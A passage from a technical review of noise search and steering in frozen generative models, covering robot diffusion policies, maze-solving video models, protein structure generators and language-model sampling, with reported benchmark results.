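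Patil and colleagues compared constant noise vectors with DSRL on the five DexMimicGen tasks, with 5,000 and 10,000 attempts. DSRL did slightly better when the policy used two denoising steps. When it used eight, the constant vectors did better than DSRL, which did worse than ordinary noise.

The result with eight steps is surprising because Wagenmaker and colleagues had found that the number of denoising steps made almost no difference to DSRL on Can. The settings may have been unsuitable, or the difference may arise because the DexMimicGen policies take camera images as input, whereas the Can policy takes exact positions. The comparison shows that DSRL can fail where a simple search works, but not that observation-dependent noise is worse in principle. An ideal actor could output the best constant vector for every observation, and so do at least as well.

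The noise that DSRL chooses for π₀ is also unlike ordinary noise. Learning to set 1,600 numbers was difficult, so Wagenmaker and colleagues had the actor choose 32 numbers and repeated them at all 50 steps. On LIBERO, they limited each number to between −1 and 1, which is a normal range for a single Gaussian draw. But if the actor chooses 1, the average over the 50 steps is also 1, whereas the average of 50 independent draws has a standard deviation of only 0.14. An average of 1 is seven standard deviations from zero, so ordinary sampling would essentially never produce it. DSRL's success therefore shows what the frozen weights can do with unusual input, and is weaker evidence about what π₀ does in normal use.

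Later methods restrict the noise in other ways. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* learns a change to the noise and penalises changes that take it too far from the usual distribution. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) limits the actor to a few main directions. *LoRN* (2026) also uses a small number of directions, and studies policies that generate a video of the future along with the robot's actions. In these policies, redrawing the video noise changed the planned actions more than redrawing the action noise did, even though the action noise is the more obvious one to search.

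### Random, zero and learned noise

Fixing the noise removes random variation and also selects a particular behaviour. An all-zero vector helps separate the two effects because it removes the variation without any search. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested six frozen policies with random noise, with zeros and with noise from a trained actor. The table gives the average return over five evaluation seeds. Returns are comparable only within a row.

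| Task | Random | Zero | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged simulated walker) | 160.9 | 171.9 | 179.3 |
| Humanoid | 119.9 | 192.8 | 206.5 |
| Franka arm | 154.2 | 155.6 | 157.5 |
| Anymal-D (four-legged robot) | 19.4 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| Unitree Go2 (four-legged robot) | 24.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| Unitree H1 (humanoid robot) | 26.1 | 28.7 | 29.6 |

All-zero noise beat random noise on every task, and noise from the learned actor did best. On five of the six tasks, zeros achieved more than half of the learned actor's improvement, and on the Go2 they achieved 95% of it. The remaining differences between zeros and the learned actor on the Go2 and Anymal-D were no larger than the variation between seeds. These policies were trained with reinforcement learning, which uses random noise to explore. They no longer need to explore after training, so removing the noise may help them more than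 it would help policies that imitate demonstrations.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on π₀.₅, which learned mainly from demonstrations. All-zero noise raised its LIBERO success rate from 93.8% to 95.7%. Subtracting only the noise's average over time instead raised it to 96.7%, so some of the remaining noise seems to help this policy.

Evaluations of a golden ticket should compare it with an all-zero vector as well as with fresh noise, since the all-zero vector needs no search. The ablation on the six policies lacks a different comparison, a constant vector found by search, so it cannot separate the benefit of choosing good noise from the benefit of adapting it to each state.

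Generative policies can keep several ways of doing a task available, but Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2026) found in *Much Ado About Noising* that this is not why they succeed on common robot benchmarks. On such tasks, a fixed noise vector that always favours one way may therefore hurt performance little. It could hurt more where a robot has to try another approach after the first one fails.

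### Behaviour that no one demonstrated

In their obstacle-avoidance experiment, Patil and colleagues found a route that was not among the demonstrations. This shows that a policy's support, the set of movements it can produce, need not match the set of movements people demonstrated in its training data.

A policy that fitted a finite set of demonstrations perfectly would only reproduce the demonstrated movements. A real network also produces new ones because it smooths over the gaps between examples. In the earlier example of an obstacle with demonstrated positions near −1 and +1, a deterministic sampler maps noise to movement continuously, so a narrow band of z near zero must produce positions in between. A new route isn't necessarily a good one, because the robot will hit the obstacle unless there is a safe gap at those positions.

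Conversely, a few demonstrations of an unusual movement may have so little influence on training that the policy almost never produces it.

To explain why DSRL can learn safely from old recordings, Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that a diffusion policy turns any noise vector into a movement that resembles its training data. The obstacle experiment suggests that this is only approximately true. So does their advice to limit the size of the noise, because they warn that a policy may be unreliable on values it rarely saw in training.

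The test of π₀ on LIBERO is a more useful case of generalisation. The task was to put cream cheese in a tray, and none of the 1,693 demonstrations used to fine-tune the model for LIBERO came from that group of tasks. The policy succeeded about 20% of the time before any steering, and DSRL raised this to nearly 100%. The policy could therefore already do the task some of the time without having been fine-tuned on it. It may have learned this ability in π₀'s earlier training, which included more than 10,000 hours of robot data.

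Support also depends on whether one considers a single planned movement or a whole attempt. Suppose 1% of noise vectors produce the first part of an unusual route, and the robot has to make the same choice in five successive plans. With fresh noise each time, the chance is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If roughly the same vectors lead to that choice in all five situations, drawing one vector and reusing it raises the chance to about 1%. In normal use, the policy produces each movement along the route, but almost never the complete route.

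The same reasoning may explain some of DSRL's largest gains. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested it on ten simulated tasks where the base policies succeeded in at most 3% of attempts, training the actor only on existing recordings. Success rose on eight of the ten, to 93% on one task and 88% on another, while two stayed at 0%. If a task takes 20 correct decisions and a policy with ordinary noise gets each one right 70% of the time, only 0.08% of attempts succeed. An actor that chooses the noise well at every step can succeed often using only movements that are already common under ordinary noise.

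A policy's base success rate therefore poorly predicts how much steering can improve the policy. In another experiment, two policies for the Can task differed in size but had nearly the same base rate, and DSRL improved the larger one faster. Wagenmaker and colleagues suspect that the larger network had learned a wider range of potentially successful movements, but they cannot yet measure that range before training the actor.

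## Searching the noise of video and protein generators

When a model generates a video of a scene or the structure of a protein, each new input can have its own noise search. The noise therefore has to suit only that input, unlike a robot's fixed noise vector, which has to suit many.

### Mazes solved in video

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, ran such searches on more than 480 mazes with two frozen video models, Wan2.2-14B and HunyuanVideo-1.5. In the main set, called Frozen Lake, an elf has to cross a grid to reach a gift without entering a lake. The model receives a picture of the maze and a written instruction, and generates a video of about five seconds. A program tracks the elf and accepts any safe route to the gift. Because the picture fixes the layout, changing the noise should change little besides the route.

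Both models use flow matching, so a preview of the result is available at every step. If v is the network's estimate of the velocity at time t, the current guess at the finished video is

x̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)v

Newman and colleagues decoded these guesses during denoising. For each guess, they mapped the total movement in each grid cell and compared the map with that of the finished video. In Wan, the cosine similarity averaged 0.93 over 163 small mazes after 5 of the 40 steps, and was close to 1 after 10. HunyuanVideo takes only eight steps, but its route was settled after a similar fraction of them.

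Routes that start in the same corner always overlap a little, so the 0.93 should be compared with the average cosine for videos from different noise vectors, which was only about 0.32. Adding fresh noise partway through a run produced a new route close to the old one, with an average cosine of at least 0.75. The starting noise therefore determines most of the route. Altering partly denoised videos, as EvoSearch does, would explore fewer routes than drawing new starting noise.

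### Dropping weak noise vectors early

If the route is visible after five steps, finishing a video with a bad route wastes the other 35. Newman and colleagues used this in a form of random search:

1. Draw many noise vectors and denoise each for five steps.
2. Decode the blurry preview, find the elf by its movement, and score its route.
3. Finish only the two videos with the best scores.

The score is the fraction of the distance to the gift that the elf has covered, minus half the fraction of frames in which the elf is on a lake. Computing it requires the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes, but not the correct route. The search also needs access to the intermediate steps, so it isn't fully black-box.

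Generating ten complete videos takes 400 denoising steps. With early screening, the same number of steps covers two complete videos, which take 80 steps, and 64 more previews, which take the other 320, so the search can consider 66 noise vectors. The table shows the share of mazes that Wan solved. With either method, the scorer picks two finished videos, and the maze counts as solved if at least one of them succeeds. The last column adds chaining, which uses up to three times as many steps.

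| Mazes | Ordinary sampling, 400 steps | Early screening, 400 steps | Screening and chaining, up to 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 86.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 6 × 6 grid | 43.6% | 55.1% | 88.5% |
| 8 × 8 grid | 22.1% | 33.8% | 46.8% |
| 10 × 10 grid | 9.9% | 19.7% | 22.5% |
| Any grid, route of 10 to 13 moves | 7.3% | 16.4% | 67.3% |

Judging by the percentages, early screening solved 158 of 302 mazes and ordinary sampling solved 124. The gain was about 10 to 12 percentage points on every grid size, so luck is an unlikely explanation. HunyuanVideo also improved, from 38.2% to 51.3% on the smallest grids and from 1.4% to 5.6% on the largest, with 80 steps for each method.

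Counting only denoising steps makes the screening method look slightly more efficient than it is, because decoding each preview also takes time. By the paper's timings, 66 previews and two complete videos take about 93 minutes on the small grids, while ten complete videos take 82. In a comparison with a smaller budget, ordinary sampling needed 3.2 times as long to match early screening on 4 × 4 grids, but only 1.1 times as long on 10 × 10 grids. On the larger grids, previews after 10 or 15 steps worked better than previews after five, so the route seems to become fixed later in harder mazes.

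### The mazes that stayed unsolved

The length of the route mattered far more than the number of lakes. On 8 × 8 grids, success had a correlation of −0.81 with route length and almost none with the share of lake cells. Wan usually solved routes of up to nine moves, even on large grids, but fewer than 10% of those with 13 moves or more. Newman and colleagues suggest that the video is too short for the elf to finish the long routes.

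Chaining tests this explanation by taking the frame in which the elf has come closest to the gift by a valid route and starting another video from it. On routes of 10 to 13 moves, this raised the number of solved mazes from 9 to 37 out of 55. The abstract reports a rise from 7% to 67%, but that compares chaining with ordinary sampling that had a third of the budget. More steps alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap, but the study doesn't include ordinary sampling with 1,200 steps. A program also chooses where each new video begins, so a chained solution is evidence about the generator and that program together, not about the noise alone.

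Even with chaining, more than three quarters of the 10 × 10 mazes stayed unsolved, as did 85% of those with routes of 14 moves or more. Early screening alone solved none of the 10 × 10 mazes with the gift in the far corner. Most failures came from a lack of good candidates, not from the scorer. In a separate check on 10 × 10 grids, the pool contained a solution for 11.3% of the mazes, and the scorer's top two videos included one for 9.9%. The gap was wider on 6 × 6 grids, where the figures were 51.3% and 41.0%.

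In many failed videos, the maze itself changed. The gift slid towards the elf, or a second elf appeared next to the gift. To study such failures, the researchers built a few special mazes:

| Maze | Share of single videos that succeeded | Mazes solved by early screening |
|---|---|---|
| One or two moves to the gift | 60% | 4 of 4 |
| Over 75% lakes, with one narrow path | 69% | 4 of 4 |
| Gift two cells away, but an 8-move detour | 29% | 2 of 2 |
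| Gift next to the elf, but behind a lake, with a 4- or 5-move detour | 6% | 1 of 4 |
| Gift two cells away, but a 12-move detour | 0% | None |

The fourth kind is short enough for a single video, so length can't explain why the elf usually walked straight through the lake. The model seems to have a strong tendency to send the elf directly towards a nearby gift, and changing the noise only occasionally overcomes this.

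### Agreement in place of a scorer

A scorer given the lakes' positions adds outside information to the search. In *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026) improved maze solving without such a scorer. They generated ten videos of each maze with MiniMax-H3, a newer video model with 33 billion parameters, and kept the most common route. On 270 mazes with grids from 4 × 4 to 6 × 6, the share of valid solutions rose from 59.1% for a single video to 82.2%. The counting rule doesn't check for lakes, so the improvement must have come from information in the model's own outputs.

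Correct routes tended to recur more than wrong ones. A route shared by at least four of the ten videos was valid 90.0% of the time, compared with 24.8% for a route that appeared once. When another model chose among the same ten videos, its choices were valid in only 53.3% of mazes, a lower rate than for a single random video. A search with a poor scorer can therefore hide an ability that ordinary sampling reveals.

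Voting can also give an answer that hardly any single output contains. In a second task, the model had to mark a target object in a picture, or leave the picture unchanged if there was no target. When there was no target, single videos left the picture unchanged only 0.6% of the time. But the false marks landed in different places, so the rule that nine of ten marks must agree rejected them in 99.3% of cases. Searching the noise for a correct video would have been very difficult for these pictures.

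Voting fails when most noise vectors lead to the same error. In a third task, the model had to colour the object that a phrase described. Even among pixels coloured in all ten videos, only 64.6% belonged to the right object.

Ni and colleagues also confirmed that previews can replace finished videos, since reading the answer after 20 of 49 steps hardly changed the results and cut the time per video from 164 to 78 seconds. They then retrained the model to reproduce its own consensus answers, which raised the share of valid mazes from a single video to 66.1% after the first stage and 95.6% after the second. The training used no correct solutions, but it changed the weights, so the final figure isn't a result for the frozen model.

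### Several possible futures for one scene

A maze search needs only one valid route, but a bottle flip or a rolling bowling ball can end in several ways. In *PAWBench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether video models produce all of them. For each of 25 scenes, they listed the valid outcomes and generated 50 videos from the same picture and instruction. They then measured coverage, the share of listed outcomes that appeared at least once. A language model that can read images classified each ending, and average coverage included only scenes where at least 20 of the 50 videos had a readable ending on the list.

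With independent noise vectors, several videos may repeat one outcome while another never appears. Pu and colleagues therefore also tried Couple to Control, a method that spreads the vectors out. It draws five ordinary vectors, subtracts their mean z̄ from each, and rescales the result:

z̃ᵢ = √(5/4) (zᵢ − z̄)

Subtracting the mean lowers the variance to 4/5, and the factor in front restores it to 1, so each new vector on its own is still standard Gaussian noise. But any two vectors in a group now have a correlation of −1/4, which puts them about 12% further apart than independent draws. Ten such groups make 50 videos. The method spreads out the draws without using any scores, so it isn't a search.

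| Model | Coverage with independent noise | Coverage with spread-out noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 63.4% | 69.2% |
| LTX-2.3 | 71.7% | 74.8% |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 55.2% | 63.9% |

This method bears on ability because it leaves the chance of each outcome in any single video unchanged. If that chance is zero, no arrangement of Gaussian vectors will produce the outcome. So if an outcome turns up only with spread-out noise, the model could already produce it, and the first 50 videos lacked it because the sampling failed to find it. Such failures are common with rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 1% is missing from 50 independent videos 61% of the time.

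The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how much the method can help. Suppose an outcome has probability p in each video. A group of five includes it with probability at most 5p, so at least one of ten groups includes it with probability at most 1 − (1 − 5p)¹⁰. For fifty independent videos, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. At p = 4%, these are 89.3% and 87.0%, and no other value of p gives a noticeably larger gap. Spreading the noise in groups of five should therefore raise average coverage by no more than about 2.3 percentage points.

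All three measured gains are larger than that, at 5.8, 3.1 and 8.7 points, so the excess must have other causes. Chance is one, since each condition had only one set of 50 videos per scene. The set of scenes counted also changed, from 23 to 22 for Wan2.2. Classification errors could also contribute, because one misclassified video is enough to add an outcome. In a check on 888 videos with clear endings, the classifier agreed with a panel of people 81.3% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that 50 videos can miss outcomes a model can produce, but weak evidence that spreading the noise is an effective way to find them.

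Two other tests by Pu and colleagues point to poor exploration. In the first, coverage kept rising for three of four models when the number of videos doubled to 100. In the second, the instruction named the desired ending, and the 50 requests were divided evenly among the valid outcomes. Coverage reached 76.2% for Wan2.2 and 87.3% for Cosmos 3 Super, so these models could show many endings that they rarely showed when the instruction didn't name them. However, naming the ending changes the prompt, so the second test measures whether a model can depict an outcome on request, not whether that outcome is likely under the original instruction.

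### Fitting a protein structure to measurements

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. BioEmu is a diffusion model that generates likely shapes for a given chain. In *Seek and You Shall Fold*, Sellam, Bojan and colleagues (2025) searched BioEmu's noise for shapes that fit data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a laboratory technique that probes atoms with magnetic fields. The data included NOE restraints, which limit the distance between pairs of nearby hydrogen atoms, and chemical shifts, which depend on each atom's immediate surroundings.

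Comparing a structure with measured chemical shifts requires a program that predicts the shifts from the structure. The usual programs provide no gradient, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm is less clearly necessary for the NOE score, which is the share of violated restraints multiplied by the average size of the violations. This equals the average violation over all restraints, with satisfied ones counted as zero. That average has a gradient almost everywhere, so a gradient method could probably have used it too. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

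BioEmu normally uses a stochastic sampler, whose added noise would hide the effect of a small mutation. Sellam and colleagues therefore switched to the deterministic ODE sampler. It can also run backwards, from a finished structure to the noisy state that leads to it, and each mutation depends on this:

1. Run the sampler backwards from a parent structure to a chosen noise level.
2. Draw a random alternative state at the same noise level.
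3. Pick one residue and replace its numbers in the parent's state with those from the alternative.
4. Run the sampler forwards to get the child structure.

Changing one residue at a time preserves most of the parent's fold. The noise level falls as the search proceeds, so early mutations can change the overall shape and later ones make fine adjustments. With a constant noise level, the score stopped improving sooner. After the first reduction in noise level, the search, like EvoSearch with images, changes partly denoised structures rather than pure starting noise.

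The algorithm has no crossover, although crossover worked well in Jajal and colleagues' image searches. Sellam and colleagues expected that combining two parents would cause large, destabilising jumps. This is plausible for a protein chain, because residues from two different folds may not fit together, but they report no results with crossover.

### How well the structures fit

The NOE tests used five proteins whose folds both BioEmu and AlphaFold 3, a leading structure predictor, had predicted at least partly wrong. Each search started from AlphaFold 3's prediction and usually ran for 250 rounds with a population of 100. The table gives the average violation in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), so lower is better. The last column shows the violation for the published structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

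| Protein | AlphaFold 3 | Best structure from the search | Published structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1DEC | 1.066 | 0.118 | 0.128 |
| 2LI3 | 1.100 | 0.0001 | 0.026 |
| 3BBG | 0.722 | 0.318 | 0.320 |
| 2KKZ | 0.284 | 0.149 | 0.145 |
| 1PQX | 0.141 | 0.059 | 0.043 |

Sellam and colleagues report that the search also beat ordinary BioEmu samples on all five proteins, but the table of scores omits those samples, and the paper doesn't state how many the comparison included. The search scored up to about 25,000 structures per protein, so a fair comparison would take the best of 25,000 ordinary samples. Without that comparison, the results show that the frozen model can produce well-fitting structures, but not how much the genetic algorithm improved on random search.

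For three proteins, the search result fitted the restraints better than the published structure did. The better fit doesn't make the result more accurate, because the search optimised only this score, while published NMR structures usually have to satisfy other measurements as well. For 1DEC and 2LI3, the paper's images show that the search corrected badly folded regions and recovered the published fold.

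A simpler test used 4OLE, a protein with two known shapes. A stretch of nine residues forms a helix in shape A and a flat strand in shape B. Ordinary BioEmu samples resembled B and never showed A. The researchers started from B and scored structures by how well their short distances matched those in A, and the search recovered the helix. Because the score used distances from A, the test shows that BioEmu's sampler can reach A when guided there, but not that BioEmu would have identified A as a likely shape.

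Chemical shifts worked much less well. For 1DEC, the researchers used artificial shifts that the prediction program UCBShift had calculated from the published structure, so that structure would have had a perfect score. After 1,700 rounds the score had improved, but the search had not found the right fold. A second protein, 1DFU, gave the same result after 600 rounds with real measurements. The NOE search had already found the right fold for 1DEC with the same frozen generator, so the generator can produce it. The shifts may have given the search too little guidance, or quite different structures may have nearly the same predicted shifts.

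### Search spaces built from examples

Protein generators take thousands of noise numbers, and scoring one design can be slow. Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, reduce the number of choices by searching only among mixtures of a few example noise vectors. With K examples, called seeds, a new vector is

z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K, where w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K² = 1

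The condition on the weights keeps the variance at 1, as in EvoSearch's mutation rule, which is the special case with two vectors. The condition also removes one degree of freedom, so K seeds give a space with K − 1 dimensions. The method, O³, restricts the weights to positive values and maps them onto a cube, where standard search methods such as CMA-ES can work.

Willis and colleagues tested whether similar mixtures have similar scores by comparing pairs of noise vectors whose cosine similarity varied. The closer two vectors were in direction, the closer their scores were, both for images from Flux and for proteins from RFdiffusion, which designs protein backbones. This is more direct evidence of a smooth landscape than the two-dimensional maps in the EvoSearch study.

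The search can't find a good vector unless it is close to some mixture of the seeds, so the choice of seeds matters. Adding seeds increases the range of vectors the search can find but makes the space harder to search. In one protein experiment, three seeds worked best with a budget of 20 structures, and seven worked best with a budget of 500.

### Designing longer proteins

The most striking result for O³ concerns proteins of 600 residues, a length at which RFdiffusion rarely produces a usable design. Its noise for such a protein consists of 1,800 position numbers and 600 rotations. Willis and colleagues searched mixtures of 24 seeds instead, which left 23 numbers to choose. They scored each design in four steps:

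1. RFdiffusion turns the noise into a backbone, the protein's shape without its amino acids.
2. ProteinMPNN, another model, proposes eight amino-acid sequences for that backbone.
3. AlphaFold2 predicts how each sequence would fold.
4. The score is the typical distance between the backbone and the closest of the eight predictions. A distance below 2 Å counts as a success.

Taking the best of eight sequences is reasonable here because the designer needs only one. Each method scored 200 backbones per run, and the table gives medians over ten runs.

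| Method | Best distance | Successful designs | Distinct shapes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2.33 Å | 0 | 0 |
| O³ with random seeds | 1.19 Å | 7 | 4 |
| O³ with selected seeds | 1.08 Å | 12 | 5.5 |

The comparison with random seeds is the fair one, because the researchers selected seeds by scoring another 100 backbones and keeping the best 24, and they did not count those 100 against the budget. None of the selected seeds was a success, so the search found designs better than any of them. Selection also made the results more consistent. The worst runs with random seeds ended at about 2.8 Å, compared with 1.8 Å for selected seeds.

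"Successful" is a looser standard here than in the original RFdiffusion work, which also required AlphaFold2's own estimate of its error to be below 5. The search lowered the median best value from 9.07 to 6.34 with random seeds and 6.84 with selected ones, but no run reached 5, so O³ produced no successful design of this length by the original standard. Willis and colleagues left the error estimate out of the score to keep the search simple, and they suggest optimising both measures together.

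In a second experiment, the researchers used Boltz-2, a structure predictor, to look for a particular known shape of the protein calmodulin. They scored similarity to that shape from 0 to 1, where values above 0.5 usually mean the same overall fold. With 100 scored structures, O³ reached about 0.68, compared with about 0.65 for the best ordinary sample. With 1,000, it reached about 0.78, about the same as a method that fine-tuned the model. Choosing mixtures at random did no better than ordinary sampling with a budget of 100, so the gain came from adaptive search within the space.

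### Laboratory data and model predictions

Neither protein study made a new protein or took new measurements. Some of the searches used existing laboratory data, and others relied entirely on models.

| Result | Basis of the check |
|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues, NOE restraints | Real NMR measurements, also used as the search score |
| Sellam and colleagues, two shapes of 4OLE | Distances in an experimentally determined structure, also used as the search score |
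| Sellam and colleagues, chemical shifts | Real measurements for 1DFU and artificial ones for 1DEC, compared with UCBShift's predictions |
| Willis and colleagues, 600-residue designs | ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold2 only |
| Willis and colleagues, calmodulin | An experimentally determined structure, also used as the search score |

Testing the new designs independently means making the proteins and determining their structures. The NOE results would be much easier to test. Researchers could leave a random fifth of the distance restraints out of the search, then check whether the chosen structure satisfies those as well as it satisfies the rest.

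## Language models, which have no single noise input

An ordinary language model has no noise array to save and reuse. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the prompt and the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. A 500-token answer takes 500 draws, and each depends on the tokens drawn before it.

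### Moving the randomness to the start

A program can still draw all the random numbers in advance. The usual method is the Gumbel-max trick, which *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) traces to 1959. For each candidate token, the program draws a number u between 0 and 1 and converts it to Gumbel noise, g = −ln(−ln u). It then chooses the token with the highest ln p + g, where p is the token's probability.

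Suppose a story begins "The dog" and the model is choosing among three tokens:

| Next token | p | ln p | g | ln p + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 |
| ran | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| slept | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.40 | −2.01 |

Here "ran" has the highest total, and its chance of doing so on any draw of the noise is exactly 30%. This is because e^(−g) is an exponentially distributed waiting time with a mean of 1. The token with the highest total is the one with the shortest time e^(−g)/p, and each token's chance of having the shortest time equals its probability p.

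Once g is fixed for every token at every position, the prompt and the noise determine the whole text. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built such a sampler for two existing models without retraining them. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 500-token answer uses 64 million noise numbers, so they store the state of the random number generator instead of the numbers themselves.

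*Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (Draxler, Will and colleagues, 2025) uses only one number per position. The tokens divide the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to their probabilities. In the example, "sat" covers 0 to 0.5, "ran" covers 0.5 to 0.8 and "slept" covers the rest, so 0.72 gives "ran". The paper proves that the prompt and the numbers drawn up to and including a position determine the token there.

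A seed search is therefore possible in principle. One could generate a text from each of 100 seeds, score the texts and keep the best seed, but this is only best-of-N sampling. An adaptive search also needs similar noise to produce texts with similar scores.

### Why nearby noise can give a different text

In the example, "ran" beats "sat" by 0.39, so raising the noise for "sat" by 0.3 has no effect, but raising it by 0.4 changes the token to "sat". The model then continues from "The dog sat", which changes the next token's probabilities, and the rest of the noise acts on those new probabilities. The noise space is therefore divided into regions within which the text stays the same, and the text changes abruptly at their boundaries. With one noise number per position, the volume of a text's region equals the text's probability, which is tiny for most long answers.

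Changing g has the same effect as changing ln p by the same amount, so experiments on rounding errors give an idea of how sensitive long texts are to changes in g. These experiments use greedy decoding, which adds no noise and always takes the most probable token. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared ways of running one model that differ only in how the calculations are grouped and rounded. Repeating the original procedure, which checks one token at a time, changed none of 60 outputs, while checking four at a time changed 32% of 150 outputs by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th. These percentages imply a roughly 0.6% to 0.7% chance of a first change at each token, and at that rate fewer than 1% of 1,000-token answers would stay the same.

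Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between two 16-bit number formats changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. One cause, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), is that the two most probable tokens are often almost tied in reasoning models. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that a small change remains hidden in the network's internal values, and may even shrink, while two runs choose the same tokens, but that the runs quickly diverge once one token differs.

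The noise still has some consistent effect. Chatzi and colleagues generated a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The second sentence came out identical, but the plots then diverged: Lyra loses everything she loves, while Maeve is reunited with a lost sailor. With new noise, the story changed after only a few words. In a larger test on answers to chat questions, they found that reusing the noise kept texts closer to the originals than drawing new noise did. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this effect to produce versions of a student's writing that would earn a different mark but are otherwise similar.

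This gives an adaptive search little to guide it. A neighbour of a good noise vector produces the same text up to the first changed token, and the rest is close to a new sample. Keeping the first part of a good answer and resampling the rest could give much the same result. There is also no obvious reason why noise that works well for one prompt should work for another, because the noise at the 40th position will usually affect an unrelated choice of word.

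### Noise in the first token

The closest approach to noise search in an ordinary frozen language model puts all the randomness in one place. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Reasoning*, add Gaussian noise to the embedding of the first answer token. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. The method works in four steps:

1. Make several noisy copies of the embedding.
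2. Let the model complete an answer from each copy by greedy decoding, so the embedding determines the whole text.
3. Show the answers to the same model and have it write a new one. Candidates that agree with the new answer score a point, and all candidates also get a score for how probable their wording is.
4. Fit a statistical model to the scores, use it to choose new embeddings, and repeat for up to four rounds. The search varies only about 50 numbers, which a random projection expands to a full embedding.

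The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Greedy decoding solved 53.0% of the problems, the best of three voting baselines solved 73.6%, and the search solved 79.4%. With eight worked examples in the prompt, greedy decoding solved 77.4% and the search solved 84.3%. An ordinary prompt could therefore elicit much of the same ability as the search.

The search ended in its first round on 65% of the problems without examples, so trying several embeddings may account for more of the gain than adapting them. Using 20 noisy embeddings instead of one lowered accuracy to 52.2%, slightly below that of the greedy answer. The method also needs control over the model's embeddings, which a text-only service doesn't provide.

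Putting a random string in the prompt needs no such access. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) found that models given random prefixes produced varied answers even with greedy decoding, but tested this only on minimal tasks and couldn't explain why it worked. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a prompt with a random string and an instruction for a chat model to base its choices on that string. A searcher could save a string that works well, but there is little reason to expect similar strings to work as well.

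### Reasoning that starts from a noise vector

Some newer language models do take noise as an input. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, trained a model called FLaRe that works out a problem in a list of numbers before it writes an answer:

1. During training, an encoder compresses each written solution into a code of eight vectors with 512 numbers each.
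2. A flow-matching model learns to turn 4,096 Gaussian noise numbers, together with the question, into such a code, called a latent thought.
3. The same model reads the thought and writes the answer.

A separate decoder can also turn the thought into written working. The researchers take a "decoded" answer from this working and use it to check the thought. The model's "direct" answer is the one it would give in use. Replacing the thought with one from another question cut the direct answer's accuracy from 55.3% to 5.9%, which shows that the direct answer depends on the thought.

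The table shows GSM8K results for 16 independent noise draws per question. The second training stage uses the model's own solutions that reached the correct answer.

| Training and type of answer | One draw | At least one correct in 16 | Majority vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, decoded | 61.2% | 77.8% | 64.4% |
| First stage, direct | 55.3% | 67.1% | 55.6% |
| Second stage, decoded | 62.6% | 77.3% | 64.4% |
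| Second stage, direct | 59.1% | 66.2% | 58.2% |

The paper calls the single answer "greedy", but it comes from one ordinary noise draw. Pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in k attempts, measures random search with a perfect scorer, here the answer key. A user without the key must choose one of the 16 answers. After the first stage, majority voting recovers only about a fifth of the improvement for the decoded answers and almost none for the direct answers. After the second stage, voting on the direct answers does slightly worse than a single draw.

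The gap between pass@k and usable accuracy depends on how well someone can recognise a correct answer. A complete set of tests for a computer program can close the gap. Zhu and colleagues had only the model's own judgement. At least one candidate was correct for 91.8% of problems, and their search reached 79.4% accuracy. That is about two thirds of the possible improvement over the greedy answer, although their model was larger and they chose candidates differently.

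A high pass@k can also come from guessing. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the search by Zhu and colleagues included a correct answer 93.7% of the time but chose it only 67.2% of the time. Any method that produces both "yes" and "no" for every question would score 100% on the first measure. Guessing matters less on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. After the first stage, FLaRe's 16 decoded answers included only 3.4 distinct answers on average.

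According to Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, noise draws may explore more than ordinary token sampling, which mostly changes the wording and not the reasoning. Going from one draw to 32 raised the share of questions solved at least once by 17.5 percentage points for FLaRe's second stage, compared with 10.8 for a model that writes out its reasoning. But the 17.5-point gain is for decoded answers. FLaRe's direct answers gained only 7.1 points from 16 draws, so its advantage in normal use is uncertain.

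Ouali and colleagues drew the noise at random and didn't try an adaptive search. FLaRe seems better suited to adaptive search than ordinary language models, because its noise has a known distribution and determines the thought exactly. The researchers also damaged the codes during training to teach the decoder to map nearby codes to the same solution. Without this step, a code close to the right one could produce a solution with the same plan but different numbers.

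In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), Draxler, Geyer and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to turn noise directly into text. Each model writes blocks of up to 16 tokens, because longer blocks are harder to reconstruct from the noise. The noise mainly replaces the usual random sampling of tokens, so a long answer still depends on a long series of random choices.

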